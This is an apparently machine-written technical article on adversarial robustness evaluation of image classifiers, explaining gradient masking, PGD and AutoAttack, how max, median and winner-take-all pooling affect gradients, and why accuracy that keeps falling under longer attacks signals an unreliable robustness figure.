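# Gradient masking by non-differentiable pooling, and what falling accuracy under long attacks reveals

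## Adversarial accuracy and gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a machine-learning model has adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead towards them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model misclassify it. For instance, an image classifier might label an altered photograph of a cat as a truck, even though the photograph looks unchanged to a person. Researchers usually search for such inputs by following the gradient, which is the list of derivatives of the model's error with respect to each pixel. If the gradient is not useful, the search fails and a vulnerable model can appear robust.

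Many components of a neural network can mask gradients. One family is pooling, which combines several values into fewer, for example by taking an average, a maximum, a median or a selection of the largest few. Averaging is smooth, but operations that select or sort have no derivative at some inputs, and in some designs the output jumps there. How far to trust a robustness figure for a network with such a component depends on how the figure was obtained.

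### The perturbation bound and the attacker

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. For a natural input x, a distance measure D and a small number ε, an input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. For images, the distance is most often the largest change to any single pixel value, written ℓ∞, so the perturbation bound ε limits each pixel separately. A small ε is meant to ensure that the picture still shows the same thing, so a correct classifier should give the same answer.

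On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, most researchers set ε to 8/255. This lets the attacker shift each pixel value, which runs from 0 to 255, by up to 8 levels in either direction, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. An image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values, each with up to 17 permitted levels, so nobody can try all the combinations.

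The attacks that matter here are mostly white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the model's architecture, its parameters and how any defence works. Carlini and colleagues base this assumption on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. Random numbers that the model draws afresh for each input can fairly be kept secret, so the attacker knows only their distribution. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. A white-box attacker can do that too, so a model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box one.

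### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to test networks and to train them. It repeats one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y) ) )

Here xᵗ is the altered image after t steps and y is the correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of that probability. The gradient ∇ₓL holds one derivative per pixel value. (The word "descent" is a convention: the attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.)

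The sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative, so every pixel value with a nonzero derivative moves by the same amount α, the step size. This suits a bound that applies to each pixel separately, because moving one pixel less does not let another move more. If the loss were exactly linear around the current image, the sign step would raise it more than any other step that moves no pixel by more than α. The projection Π then moves any value that has left the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, or the valid range of pixel values, back to the nearest edge.

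The strength of the attack depends on the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues changed pixel values by 2 levels per step, up to 8 levels from the original, so a pixel needs four steps to reach the limit and eight to cross the whole interval. Their network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. A single large step cut this to 56.1%, seven PGD steps to 50.0%, and twenty to 45.8%.

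A restart is a fresh run from another random starting point inside the bound, and the attacker counts an image as broken if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues attacked a single network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε at 0.3, varying the number of steps and restarts separately. The network classified 93.2% of the digits correctly after one run of 40 steps and 91.8% after one run of 100 steps. With twenty runs, accuracy was 90.4% at 40 steps per run and 89.3% at 100.

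Step size is harder to set well. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) point out that a fixed step does not guarantee convergence even on easy, convex problems. Their version, Auto-PGD, begins with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls, each time returning to the best image so far. Their AutoAttack package combines two forms of Auto-PGD with FAB, another gradient attack, and Square Attack, which needs no gradient and queries the model up to 5,000 times. AutoAttack has become the usual test of robustness. When they ran it on more than 50 published models, it lowered the reported accuracy of 13 by over ten percentage points.

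### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a particular attack. True robust accuracy is the share for which no adversarial example exists within the perturbation bound. Adversarial accuracy is often labelled "robust accuracy" in papers and on leaderboards, so readers can confuse the two.

The relation between them takes one line to prove. Write S(x) for the set of images within the bound around x, and a(x) for the image that attack a returns. An image counts towards true robust accuracy if the model f gives the right label on every member of S(x). It counts towards adversarial accuracy if f gives the right label on a(x). But a(x) is itself a member of S(x), so every image in the first count is also in the second:

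true robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy under a, for every attack a.

Equality holds only if the attack succeeds on every image that has an adversarial example. The inequality holds for any attack, but a crude attack gives a loose bound.

A successful attack is therefore much stronger evidence than a failed one. One misclassified image within the bound proves that the classifier is vulnerable on that image, and anyone with the model can check it by running the classifier once. A run that finds no such image is inconclusive, because another starting point or method might still work. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because its defender has to show that no attack works.

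Bounds from different attacks can also be combined image by image. Suppose one attack breaks 40 out of 100 images, and another breaks 30, including 10 that survived the first. The adversarial accuracies are 60% and 70%, but the two attacks break 50 different images between them, so true robust accuracy on those 100 images is at most 50%.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) formalizes how loose the bound can be. It defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the model's loss on the worst permitted inputs minus its loss on the inputs that the attack finds. Nobody can compute the worst-case loss exactly, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on the difference. One test case was a denoising filter in front of a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The filtered classifier had kept 75% accuracy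 in the earlier evaluation, but accuracy fell to 0% under an attack that estimated slopes from the model's outputs at randomly shifted inputs, without using its gradient.

Setting a lower limit on true robust accuracy requires certificates, which are proofs that no adversarial example exists for a given image within the bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the share of images with a certificate can never exceed AutoAttack accuracy. The same holds for adversarial accuracy under any attack, and true robust accuracy lies between the two. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, a small five-layer network trained for provable robustness on CIFAR-10 has certificates for 32.24% of the test images and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The far more accurate networks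 at the top of the leaderboard have no comparable lower limit, and attacks are the only evidence of their robustness.

### Gradient masking

The term "gradient masking" comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016), which applied it to defences that construct a model without useful gradients, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier gives an image the label of the most similar training image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters which training image is nearest, so the output stays constant and its derivative is zero nearly everywhere. The border with another class may still be close by, but the derivative gives no information about where it is.

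Papernot and colleagues showed that an attacker can get the missing directions from a substitute network. They sent inputs to a target network, recorded only the labels it returned, and trained the substitute to imitate them. They then computed adversarial examples on the substitute and tried them on the target. One target used defensive distillation, a training method that flattens the network's response around its training points. A one-step gradient attack computed on this target failed, but the same attack computed on the substitute worked at every distillation setting they tried.

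Their results on adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data as the network learns, are more mixed. They trained one network on one-step examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with changes of up to 0.3. Attacks using the network's own gradient succeeded 10.12% of the time, while examples from the substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. When they trained with ε = 0.3, the rates were 0.91% and 1.31%. The larger training perturbation had apparently given the second network some real resistance, but one-step attacks are weak by later standards, so the low rates alone are little evidence of it.

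Gradient masking can be designed into a model or arise by accident during training, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) includes examples of both. Across its models, accuracy under a one-step attack and accuracy under AutoAttack rose and fell together, apart from a few outliers. One outlier was a network with deliberately clipped gradients. The others were trained on one-step adversarial examples with a large bound of 16/255 and were not designed to mask gradients.

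In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) focused on defences whose construction makes masking unavoidable, and distinguished three causes of it.

Gradients are shattered when they are missing or wrong because an operation has no useful derivative or the arithmetic is unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The code changes only at thresholds, where one digit flips, so its derivative is zero everywhere else. Selecting and sorting inside a pooling layer cause a related problem.

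Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, sets a random selection of a network's activations to zero on every evaluation. An attacker who computes one gradient gets the right direction for one random selection, but the model then classifies the image using a different one. The original evaluation of this defence used a single gradient step.

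Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long chains of computation, where many derivatives multiply together until the product is too small or too large to use. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to rewrite an image, pixel by pixel, into a more probable one nearby before classifying it. Differentiating through all those steps amounts to differentiating through an extremely deep network.

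Three techniques can overcome these obstacles. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses the real operation to compute the model's output and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Expectation over transformation (EoT) averages the gradient over many draws of the model's randomness. A transfer attack computes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another, as Papernot and colleagues did with their substitute model.

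### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues then examined the nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Adapted attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, under the conditions each paper had stated. The accuracies below are for each defence without added adversarial training. They can't be ranked against each other because the datasets and perturbation bounds differ.

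| Defence | Images | Gradient problem | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations (compression, quilting and others) | ImageNet | shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | stochastic | 0% |
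| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | none found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none found | 15% |

Most of these designers had run iterative attacks of their own, but some had set aside the attack that would have worked. The random resizing paper dismissed averaging over many random patterns as "computationally impossible". Its strongest attack had left 32.8% accuracy, and averaging reduced that to zero. The PixelDefend paper ruled out an attack on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the computation they required, and so treated the difficulty of attacking the model as a reason to trust it.

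Combining a gradient-masking defence with adversarial training could leave a network less robust than adversarial training alone. A thermometer-encoded network trained against its designers' own attack appeared to keep 80% accuracy at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce it to 30%, below the 47% that PGD training reached without the encoding. They attributed this to training only against a weak attack, which had not taught the network to resist a stronger one.

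### A failed attack, a useless gradient, a robust model

It is easy to confuse a failed attack, an uninformative gradient, and robustness. If a model is robust, attacks within the bound will fail, but a failed attack does not prove that the model is robust. An uninformative gradient does not establish whether the model is robust.

Croce and Hein have a neat demonstration. A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive constant changes no decision on any image, so true robust accuracy stays exactly where it was. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss does change. With z for the logits and p for the resulting probabilities, it equals

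(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summed over the classes i other than y.

Large logits push p_y, the probability of the correct class, towards 1 and the other probabilities towards 0. Every term in the gradient of the loss then shrinks, until the computer rounds the result to zero. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel, so that 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes neither the classifier's decisions nor its adversarial examples, restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

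An attack can also fail when the gradient is good. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscation in the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. That network still classified 50.0% of test images correctly after a seven-step attack but 45.8% after a twenty-step attack, so at least four in every hundred images survived the shorter attack only because it stopped early.

A model can also have a useless gradient and no adversarial examples. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything has a gradient of zero everywhere, and no change to a picture of a cat will make it answer incorrectly. Finding a masked gradient therefore removes the evidence of robustness that a failed gradient attack seemed to supply, but it does not show that the model lacks robustness. The model then has to be tested with attacks that don't rely on its gradient.

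### Measured robustness in 2026

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RobustBench lists an undefended network at 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% under AutoAttack. It lists the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% under AutoAttack, less than two points below the accuracy they measured with their own 20-step attack. In April 2026 the top-ranked network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, scored 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack. It was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked it first. The 98 defended CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel (2026) took from the leaderboard in *VanillaBench* averaged 87.49% accuracy without an attack and 53.44% with one.

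Bunzel names a different network, MeanSparse, as the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. MeanSparse adds an operation to the Bartoldson network that flattens small variations of its internal values around their mean. When evaluators ran Auto-PGD with BPDA, accuracy fell to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks the model second on that lower figure. The apparent gain of 1.6 points over the unmodified network became a deficit of 0.6. RobustBench records the same reversal on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, where MeanSparse scored 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% with BPDA, against 42.66% for the network it modified.

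## What pooling does to the gradient

Software computes the gradient of a neural network by backpropagation. It starts at the loss and works back towards the pixels one layer at a time, multiplying derivatives as it goes. Suppose that a pooling operation combines the values v₁ to vₙ into a single number m. The derivative of the loss L with respect to one of those values is then

∂L/∂vᵢ = ∂L/∂m · ∂m/∂vᵢ.

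The later layers determine the first factor, and the pooling operation determines the second. If the second factor is zero, an attacker learns nothing from the gradient through m about vᵢ or the pixels that affect it, even though a slightly larger change to vᵢ might still alter the classification.

The word "non-differentiable" does not say much about how serious this problem is. Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Anisotropic Pooling for LUT-realizable CNN Image Restoration*, call the ordinary median "inherently non-differentiable", but it has a derivative wherever its inputs all differ. It lacks one only at ties, and even there its output changes continuously. A discontinuous operation is harder to attack by gradient, because an arbitrarily small change in its input can make its output jump. Pooling operations behave in four main ways:

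| Behaviour | Examples | Output as the inputs change | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | average, L_p pooling | changes gradually | spreads over the inputs |
| Kinked | maximum, median, k-th largest | changes continuously, with corners at ties | 1 for the selected input, 0 for the rest |
| Jumping | selection that sets the losers to zero | jumps at ties | correct between jumps, but takes no account of them |
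| Flat | argmax, ranks, votes | stays constant, then jumps | zero or undefined |

Proofs that a gradient attack will work often assume smoothness. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) gives such a proof for DeepFool, an attack that treats the classifier as linear at each step and moves to where that approximation puts the boundary between two classes. The paper shows that, for a two-class problem, DeepFool reaches the boundary if the gradient around the starting image is at least ζ long and changes by no more than β per unit of distance, and the boundary is less than (ζ/β)² away from the image.

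At a kink the gradient changes abruptly, so no β is large enough. A jump violates the assumption that the classifier has a derivative, and in a flat region the gradient is zero. Attacks can still succeed when these conditions fail. Most image classifiers contain ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and therefore have a kink at zero, yet gradient attacks easily break undefended ReLU networks.

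### Averages and L_p pooling

The derivative of an average with respect to each of its n inputs is 1/n. Because the average is linear, the derivative exactly predicts the effect of a change of any size.

L_p pooling raises the size of each input to a power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root:

m = (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the sum of the inputs' sizes. As p grows, the largest input dominates and m approaches the maximum. For positive inputs and p above 1, the derivative is

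∂m/∂vᵢ = (vᵢ/m)^(p−1),

so larger inputs have larger derivatives, but every positive input has some. For the inputs 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.47 with p = 5, the derivatives are about 0.37, 0.34, 0.32 and 0.29. An ordinary maximum would give 1, 0, 0 and 0.

L_p pooling is smooth except where every input in the window is zero. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) therefore classes Euclidean-norm pooling (p = 2) as nonsmooth. All-zero windows do occur in practice, because ReLU produces many zeros.

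### The maximum, the median and the k-th largest

Max pooling usually takes the largest value in each small window of a layer's output. In a 2×2 window, the largest input has a derivative of 1 and the other three have a derivative of 0. *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Tong and He, 2023) points out that backpropagation through such a layer therefore sets about three quarters of the gradient entries to zero.

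These zeros are correct because changing an input has no effect on the maximum while that input stays below the largest one. But the derivative describes only changes too small to alter which input is largest, and the gap between the two largest inputs may be tiny.

Suppose that the inputs to a max pool are 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.47, and an attacker wants to bring their maximum down to 0.45. If the attacker follows the derivative, each step lowers only the largest input, by 0.01. The first step brings the maximum to 0.49, but two inputs now have that value and both must be lowered, so the next reduction takes two steps. The one after that takes three, and the last two take four each, for a total of 14. Lowering all four inputs together would take 5 steps. The pooled value does not change in nine of the 14 steps, although the attacker is making progress.

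With a maximum, the problem arises only when the attacker wants to lower it. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 takes five steps whether the attacker moves only the largest input or all four. A median is slow to move in both directions. With inputs of 0.50, 0.49, 0.48, 0.47 and 0.46, an attacker who moves only the current median input at each step needs six steps to shift the median by 0.03 up or down, while one who moves all five inputs together needs three.

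In a real network, the attacker changes pixels and cannot directly set the inputs to a pooling window. Neighbouring inputs usually depend on overlapping patches of the image, so a change that lowers the winner may lower the other inputs too. The ratio of 14 to 5 illustrates the mechanism but is not an estimate of how much longer an attack on a real network takes.

At an exact tie the derivative does not exist, so the software must return a substitute value. For four equal inputs, one program might return 1, 0, 0 and 0, and another 0.25 for each. Boustany reports that the standard libraries assign the whole derivative to the first tied input. Ties are common in images with uniform areas, such as the plain background of a handwritten digit, though they would almost never occur among random real numbers.

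The rule for ties matters more at lower numerical precision. Boustany compared the gradients with respect to a network's weights under different rules. With 64-bit numbers, the gradients differed only by rounding errors, but with 16-bit numbers they differed clearly throughout the range of weights. An attack uses gradients with respect to pixels, which pass back through the same pooling layers, so low precision could affect it in a similar way.

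### How far an order statistic can move

Kinks can slow an attack down, but the pooled value never moves suddenly at them. If no input to a maximum changes by more than δ, the maximum does not change by more than δ either. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, state this as

|max aᵢ − max bᵢ| ≤ max |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where a and b are the inputs before and after the change.

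The same limit holds for the k-th largest value. Let s be the k-th largest input before the change, so at least k inputs are s or greater. Each of these falls by at most δ, so at least k inputs are still s − δ or greater, and the new k-th largest value cannot be below s − δ. Swapping the original and changed inputs in this argument shows that the new value cannot be above s + δ. The limit therefore applies to the median of an odd number of inputs and to the k-th-largest step in CrossMax, a method for combining several predictions.

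An average, like a maximum, changes by at most δ when each input changes by at most δ. Kim and colleagues rate average pooling as less sensitive than max pooling to the worst possible change, but they measure the change by its total Euclidean length. By that measure, averaging n values passes on at most 1/√n of the change, or half for a 2×2 window, while a maximum can pass on all of it. Average pooling loses this advantage when the limit applies to each input separately, because an attacker can push all four inputs the same way and move the average by the full δ.

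The bound applies only to the pooling step. Earlier layers can turn a change of 8/255 in each pixel into a much larger change in the inputs to the pooling window, and later layers can amplify the resulting change in its output. A network can therefore use max pooling throughout and still be completely vulnerable.

Max pooling does not protect a network well against random noise either. Kim and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with different pooling in the first stage and tested them on images with added Gaussian noise. Average pooling gave higher test accuracy than max pooling on all five datasets, including photographs of aircraft (43.1% against 27.3%) and pets (49.3% against 41.8%). The test does not use the gradient, so gradient masking cannot have distorted the result. But random noise is a much weaker test than an attack, so the result does not settle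 which network has fewer adversarial examples.

### Selections that jump

Max pooling passes on the largest value in each pool but not its position. Some networks instead keep that value in its original position and set the others to zero. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) points out that this kind of selection is discontinuous, whereas max pooling and ReLU are continuous. Because of this discontinuity, the paper proposes k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest values of a whole layer, as a defence.

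The jump arises because each position has its own weight in the next layer. Suppose two inputs are 0.50 and 0.49, only the larger is kept, and the next layer multiplies the first by +3 and the second by −3. The output is 3 · 0.50 = 1.50, and its derivative is 3 for the first input and 0 for the second. Lowering the first input by 0.02 makes the second input the larger one, so the output becomes −3 · 0.49 = −1.47, whereas the derivative implies 1.44. With a constant derivative of 3, the first input would have to fall by 0.99 to bring the output down to −1.47.

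With max pooling, both inputs would share one output and one weight. If that weight is +3, the same change takes the output from 1.50 to 1.47.

In this example, the jump goes in the direction the gradient indicates. If the second weight is +5 instead, then according to the gradient, lowering the first input should still reduce the output. But a step of 0.02 raises the output from 1.50 to 2.45, and an attack that keeps only steps that reduce the output would reject this one.

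At a tie between two inputs of value v, the output jumps by v times the difference between their weights. Training can push the weights any distance apart, so the jump can be arbitrarily large, as Xiao and colleagues note. An arbitrarily small change can trigger the jump, so the kind of limit that holds for a maximum is impossible here.

ReLU also sets values to zero, but its output is continuous because it starts doing so where the value is already zero. Sorting is continuous for a related reason. If a network sorts its values and gives each rank its own weight, the weighted sum doesn't jump when two values change places, because they are equal at that moment. *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel et al., 2020) describes sorting as a piecewise linear function with many kinks.

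### Ranks, votes and argmax

Sorting returns the values in order, while ranking returns their places in that order. Blondel and colleagues give the example of the scores 2.9, 0.1 and 1.2, which have the ranks 1, 3 and 2. The third score can move anywhere between 0.1 and 2.9 without changing any rank, so every derivative is zero. When it passes 2.9, the ranks become 2, 3 and 1.

The derivative is zero at 1.2 and also at 2.89, where a change of just over 0.01 would alter the result. Max pooling gives an attacker at least one input to move, but ranks give none. If the whole gradient passes through the ranks, PGD returns its starting image.

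Argmax, which returns the position of the largest value, is flat in the same way, and so is a vote. Suppose three of five classifiers label an image "cat" and two label it "truck". Small changes to the image leave the count at three to two, even if one of the three prefers "cat" by a very narrow margin.

Attackers can often get around flat operations easily. Every classifier ends with an argmax over its logits, but this offers no protection because the attacker computes the loss from the logits. When the five classifiers vote, the attacker can add up their scores and follow the gradient of the total. This is a simple form of BPDA, with the total as a smooth substitute for the vote.

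### Smooth substitutes

Wang and colleagues designed such a substitute for max pooling. They replaced its derivative with

exp(t·vᵢ) / (exp(t·v₁) + … + exp(t·vₙ)),

where t controls how strongly the largest input dominates. At t = 0, all the inputs have equal shares, as in an average. A very large t gives nearly the derivative of the maximum. With t = 10, the inputs 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.47 have shares of about 0.29, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.21.

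Softening the derivative of max-pooling layers helped attacks transfer from ResNet-50 to nine other ImageNet classifiers, although ResNet-50 has only one such layer. It raised the average success rate of a ten-step PGD attack by 4.07 percentage points, from roughly 18% to 22%. The gain was 7.58 points with MI-FGSM, an attack that carries momentum from one step to the next. Replacing the derivative of the network's later ReLU units raised PGD's success rate more, by about 13 points.

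Wang and colleagues found that, with MI-FGSM, even t = 0 produced better transfer than the true derivative. An input that falls just short of the maximum in one network may be the maximum in another, which could explain why including such inputs helps. The experiment measured success against other models, so it does not show that max pooling had protected ResNet-50 from direct attacks, where the true derivative is the relevant one for small steps.

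Sorting and ranking also have substitutes, including versions by Blondel and colleagues with an adjustable amount of smoothing. With very little smoothing they match the hard operations, and with a great deal of it every output of the soft sort approaches the mean of the inputs. An attacker has to use enough smoothing to avoid the original problem, but not so much that the gradient is that of a different function.

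A substitute can also introduce a new problem. The soft median of Zhang and Wu is a weighted average that gives low weights to inputs far from the mean. As its temperature falls towards zero, it approaches the input nearest the mean, which need not be the median. For the inputs 0, 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the median is 0.1 and the mean is 0.3, halfway between 0.1 and 0.5. If 0.9 rises very slightly, the nearest input becomes 0.5, while the median stays at 0.1. At a low temperature, the soft median, though smooth, therefore nearly jumps at a point where the true median is constant.

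### How much max pooling masks in practice

The most direct measurements come from *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020). Lee and Chandrakasan trained a small undefended CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional layers and two 2×2 max-pooling layers, and attacked it with a single step of 8/255. The step changed which input was the maximum in 20.60% of the max-pooling windows, but it switched only 7.73% of the ReLU units on or off. In about a fifth of the windows, the attack had therefore relied on the derivative of an input that no longer determined the window's output.

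To find out how much this mattered, they applied BPDA, replacing the maximum with L_p pooling and ReLU with a smooth function called softplus. Across eight networks on three datasets, with the perturbation bound at 4/255, the substitutions changed accuracy under PGD by less than half a percentage point. Accuracy under a one-step attack changed more. The largest change was in a network trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where accuracy fell from 49.74% to 39.69%.

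That ten-point fall is weak evidence about pooling. The network was a WideResNet, and Lee and Chandrakasan note that their 28-layer WideResNet has no max pooling, so the difference must come from replacing ReLU. In the small CIFAR-10 network, which does have max pooling, the best combination of substitutes lowered accuracy under the one-step attack from 19.50% to 18.41% at 4/255 and from 14.04% to 11.85% at 8/255. Under PGD, accuracy fell from 2.55% to 2.47% at 4/255 and from 0.24% to 0.13% at 8/255.

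These experiments changed ReLU and max pooling together, but in one comparison Lee and Chandrakasan kept the ReLU substitute fixed and varied only p, the exponent in the pooling substitute. Under a one-step attack from a random starting point, with a Euclidean bound of 0.5, accuracy was 38.85% with p = 5 and 35.67% with p = 10. The exponent alone changed accuracy by about three points, so an evaluator who tries one substitute and sees no effect has not ruled out masking by the pooling layer.

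PGD was less affected because it takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. Fewer winners change within a step, and when one does, the next gradient goes to the new winner. The substitutes also had little accuracy left to remove, since PGD had already succeeded on more than 97% of the images in the small network. The experiment therefore cannot show how much max pooling would distort the measured accuracy of a network that keeps, say, 50% under attack.

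Ordinary max pooling can make a one-step attack look weaker than it should, and it can slow an iterative attack that has to lower several nearly equal activations in turn. It cannot make the gradient vanish by itself, because the largest input always receives the full derivative, and it cannot produce the sudden jumps that winner selection does. If an undefended network with ordinary max pooling appears to resist a long PGD attack, pooling is probably not the whole explanation.

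Later comparisons have mostly used one-step attacks, which winner switches affect most. *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (2022) reports that CIFAR-10 networks became less accurate under such an attack when convolutions and ReLU units replaced their max-pooling layers. The paper attributes this to a maximum being able to change only in the direction of the winner. That is true of the derivative, but the maximum itself also changes when a losing input rises past the winner. The higher accuracy of the max-pooling networks could therefore reflect either real robustness or a gradient that omits the losing inputs.

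*Pool Me Wisely* (2025) has the same difficulty. It compares pooling methods for the output of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The success rate of a one-step attack varied with the pooling method, and the paper concludes that the choice can meaningfully influence robustness. But a one-step success rate depends both on how vulnerable the network is and on how well a single gradient describes the network.

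*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (Luu and Luu, 2025) examines spiking networks, whose units send all-or-nothing pulses. The pulse function is flat except for a jump at its threshold, so training and attacks both use a smooth substitute for its derivative. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network kept 34.33% accuracy with max pooling and 25.72% with average pooling under seven steps of PGD, an iterative attack, at 8/255. Under a one-step attack the gap was much smaller, at 46.99% and 45.71%. The network with average pooling was about two points more accurate on unaltered images.

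Luu and Luu attribute the difference to sparse gradients, meaning gradients with many zeros, which they regard as a source of robustness. The max-pooling layers had a gradient sparsity of 37.88%, and average pooling removed it. To rule out masking, they checked that the gradients kept a stable size. That check would miss the problem in the example with 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.47, where the gradient of the maximum has length 1 at all 14 steps and the attacker still takes the slow route. They acknowledge that obfuscated gradients may have influenced their benchmark results.

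Changing the pooling changes the function the network computes and the weights it learns, as well as its gradients. The max-pooling network may have fewer adversarial examples, or the attack may need more than seven steps to find them. Running the attack for longer on both networks, or giving the max-pooling network a smooth backward pass, would help distinguish these explanations.

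## Why accuracy that keeps falling with more attack steps is a warning

Running the same attack for longer is the simplest check on a robustness figure, since it takes more computing time but no new code. An evaluator attacks the same images with, say, 20, 100 and 1,000 steps and looks at whether adversarial accuracy levels off. If it is still falling at the end of this step test, the figure is suspect, for the following reasons:

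1. If an attack keeps its best result for each image, extra steps can lower adversarial accuracy but never raise it.
2. If the gradient leads towards adversarial examples, accuracy levels off early, because the attack soon breaks nearly all the images that it is going to break.
3. If accuracy is still falling after many steps, some images that count as robust have adversarial examples that the attack has not yet reached.
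4. The accuracy measured so far is then only an upper bound, and probably a loose one. It is not an estimate of true robust accuracy.

Gradient masking can make accuracy keep falling as attack steps are added, because it turns the attack's directed search into a nearly random one. Other problems can also cause this, so a falling curve means the reported accuracy can't be trusted, but it isn't enough to determine what is wrong with the model.

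### Extra steps can only lower accuracy

Suppose an attack produces one altered image per step and succeeds if the classifier gets any of them wrong. The first 100 images of a 200-step run match those of a 100-step run, so every success of the shorter run is also a success of the longer one. The adversarial accuracy after T steps, A(T), can therefore only fall or stay level as T grows.

This is true only if the longer run continues the shorter one and the attack keeps each success it finds. Plain PGD returns the last image it reaches, which may have crossed into a wrong class and back. *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense* (2019) reports that, with a smoothing step added at test time, accuracy on ImageNet first dropped and then recovered as the number of PGD steps went from 1 to 100. Without the smoothing, accuracy dropped and settled at a low level.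 The recovery could not have happened if the attack had tried every intermediate image on the smoothed classifier and kept the first one that was misclassified.

The step size also has to stay the same, because changing it changes the attack. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks with 20 steps of ε/4 each, and then with 50 steps of ε/30. For most of the training methods, accuracy fell by between 0.02 and 0.30 percentage points. For one, DAJAT, accuracy rose from 57.61% to 59.49%, so the 50-step attack was weaker against that network. Its 50 steps can move a pixel value by at most 1.67ε in total, less than the full width of the permitted interval (2ε), while the 20 larger steps could cross that interval twice.

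Croce and Hein avoid the first problem by plotting the best result so far at each step, up to 1,000 steps. Their Auto-PGD sets its step sizes according to the total number of steps, so a 1,000-step run is not a continuation of a 100-step run. In a step test that uses both, an evaluator should count an image as broken if either run breaks it.

### Accuracy levels off early when the gradient is good

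If the loss were exactly linear, the sign of each derivative would never change, so every pixel value would move to one edge of its permitted interval and stay there. With steps of size α, this would take at most 2ε/α steps from any starting point. Real losses are curved, so some pixels reverse direction and the attack takes longer. But if the gradient is a reasonable guide, most of the drop in accuracy should happen within a small multiple of 2ε/α steps.

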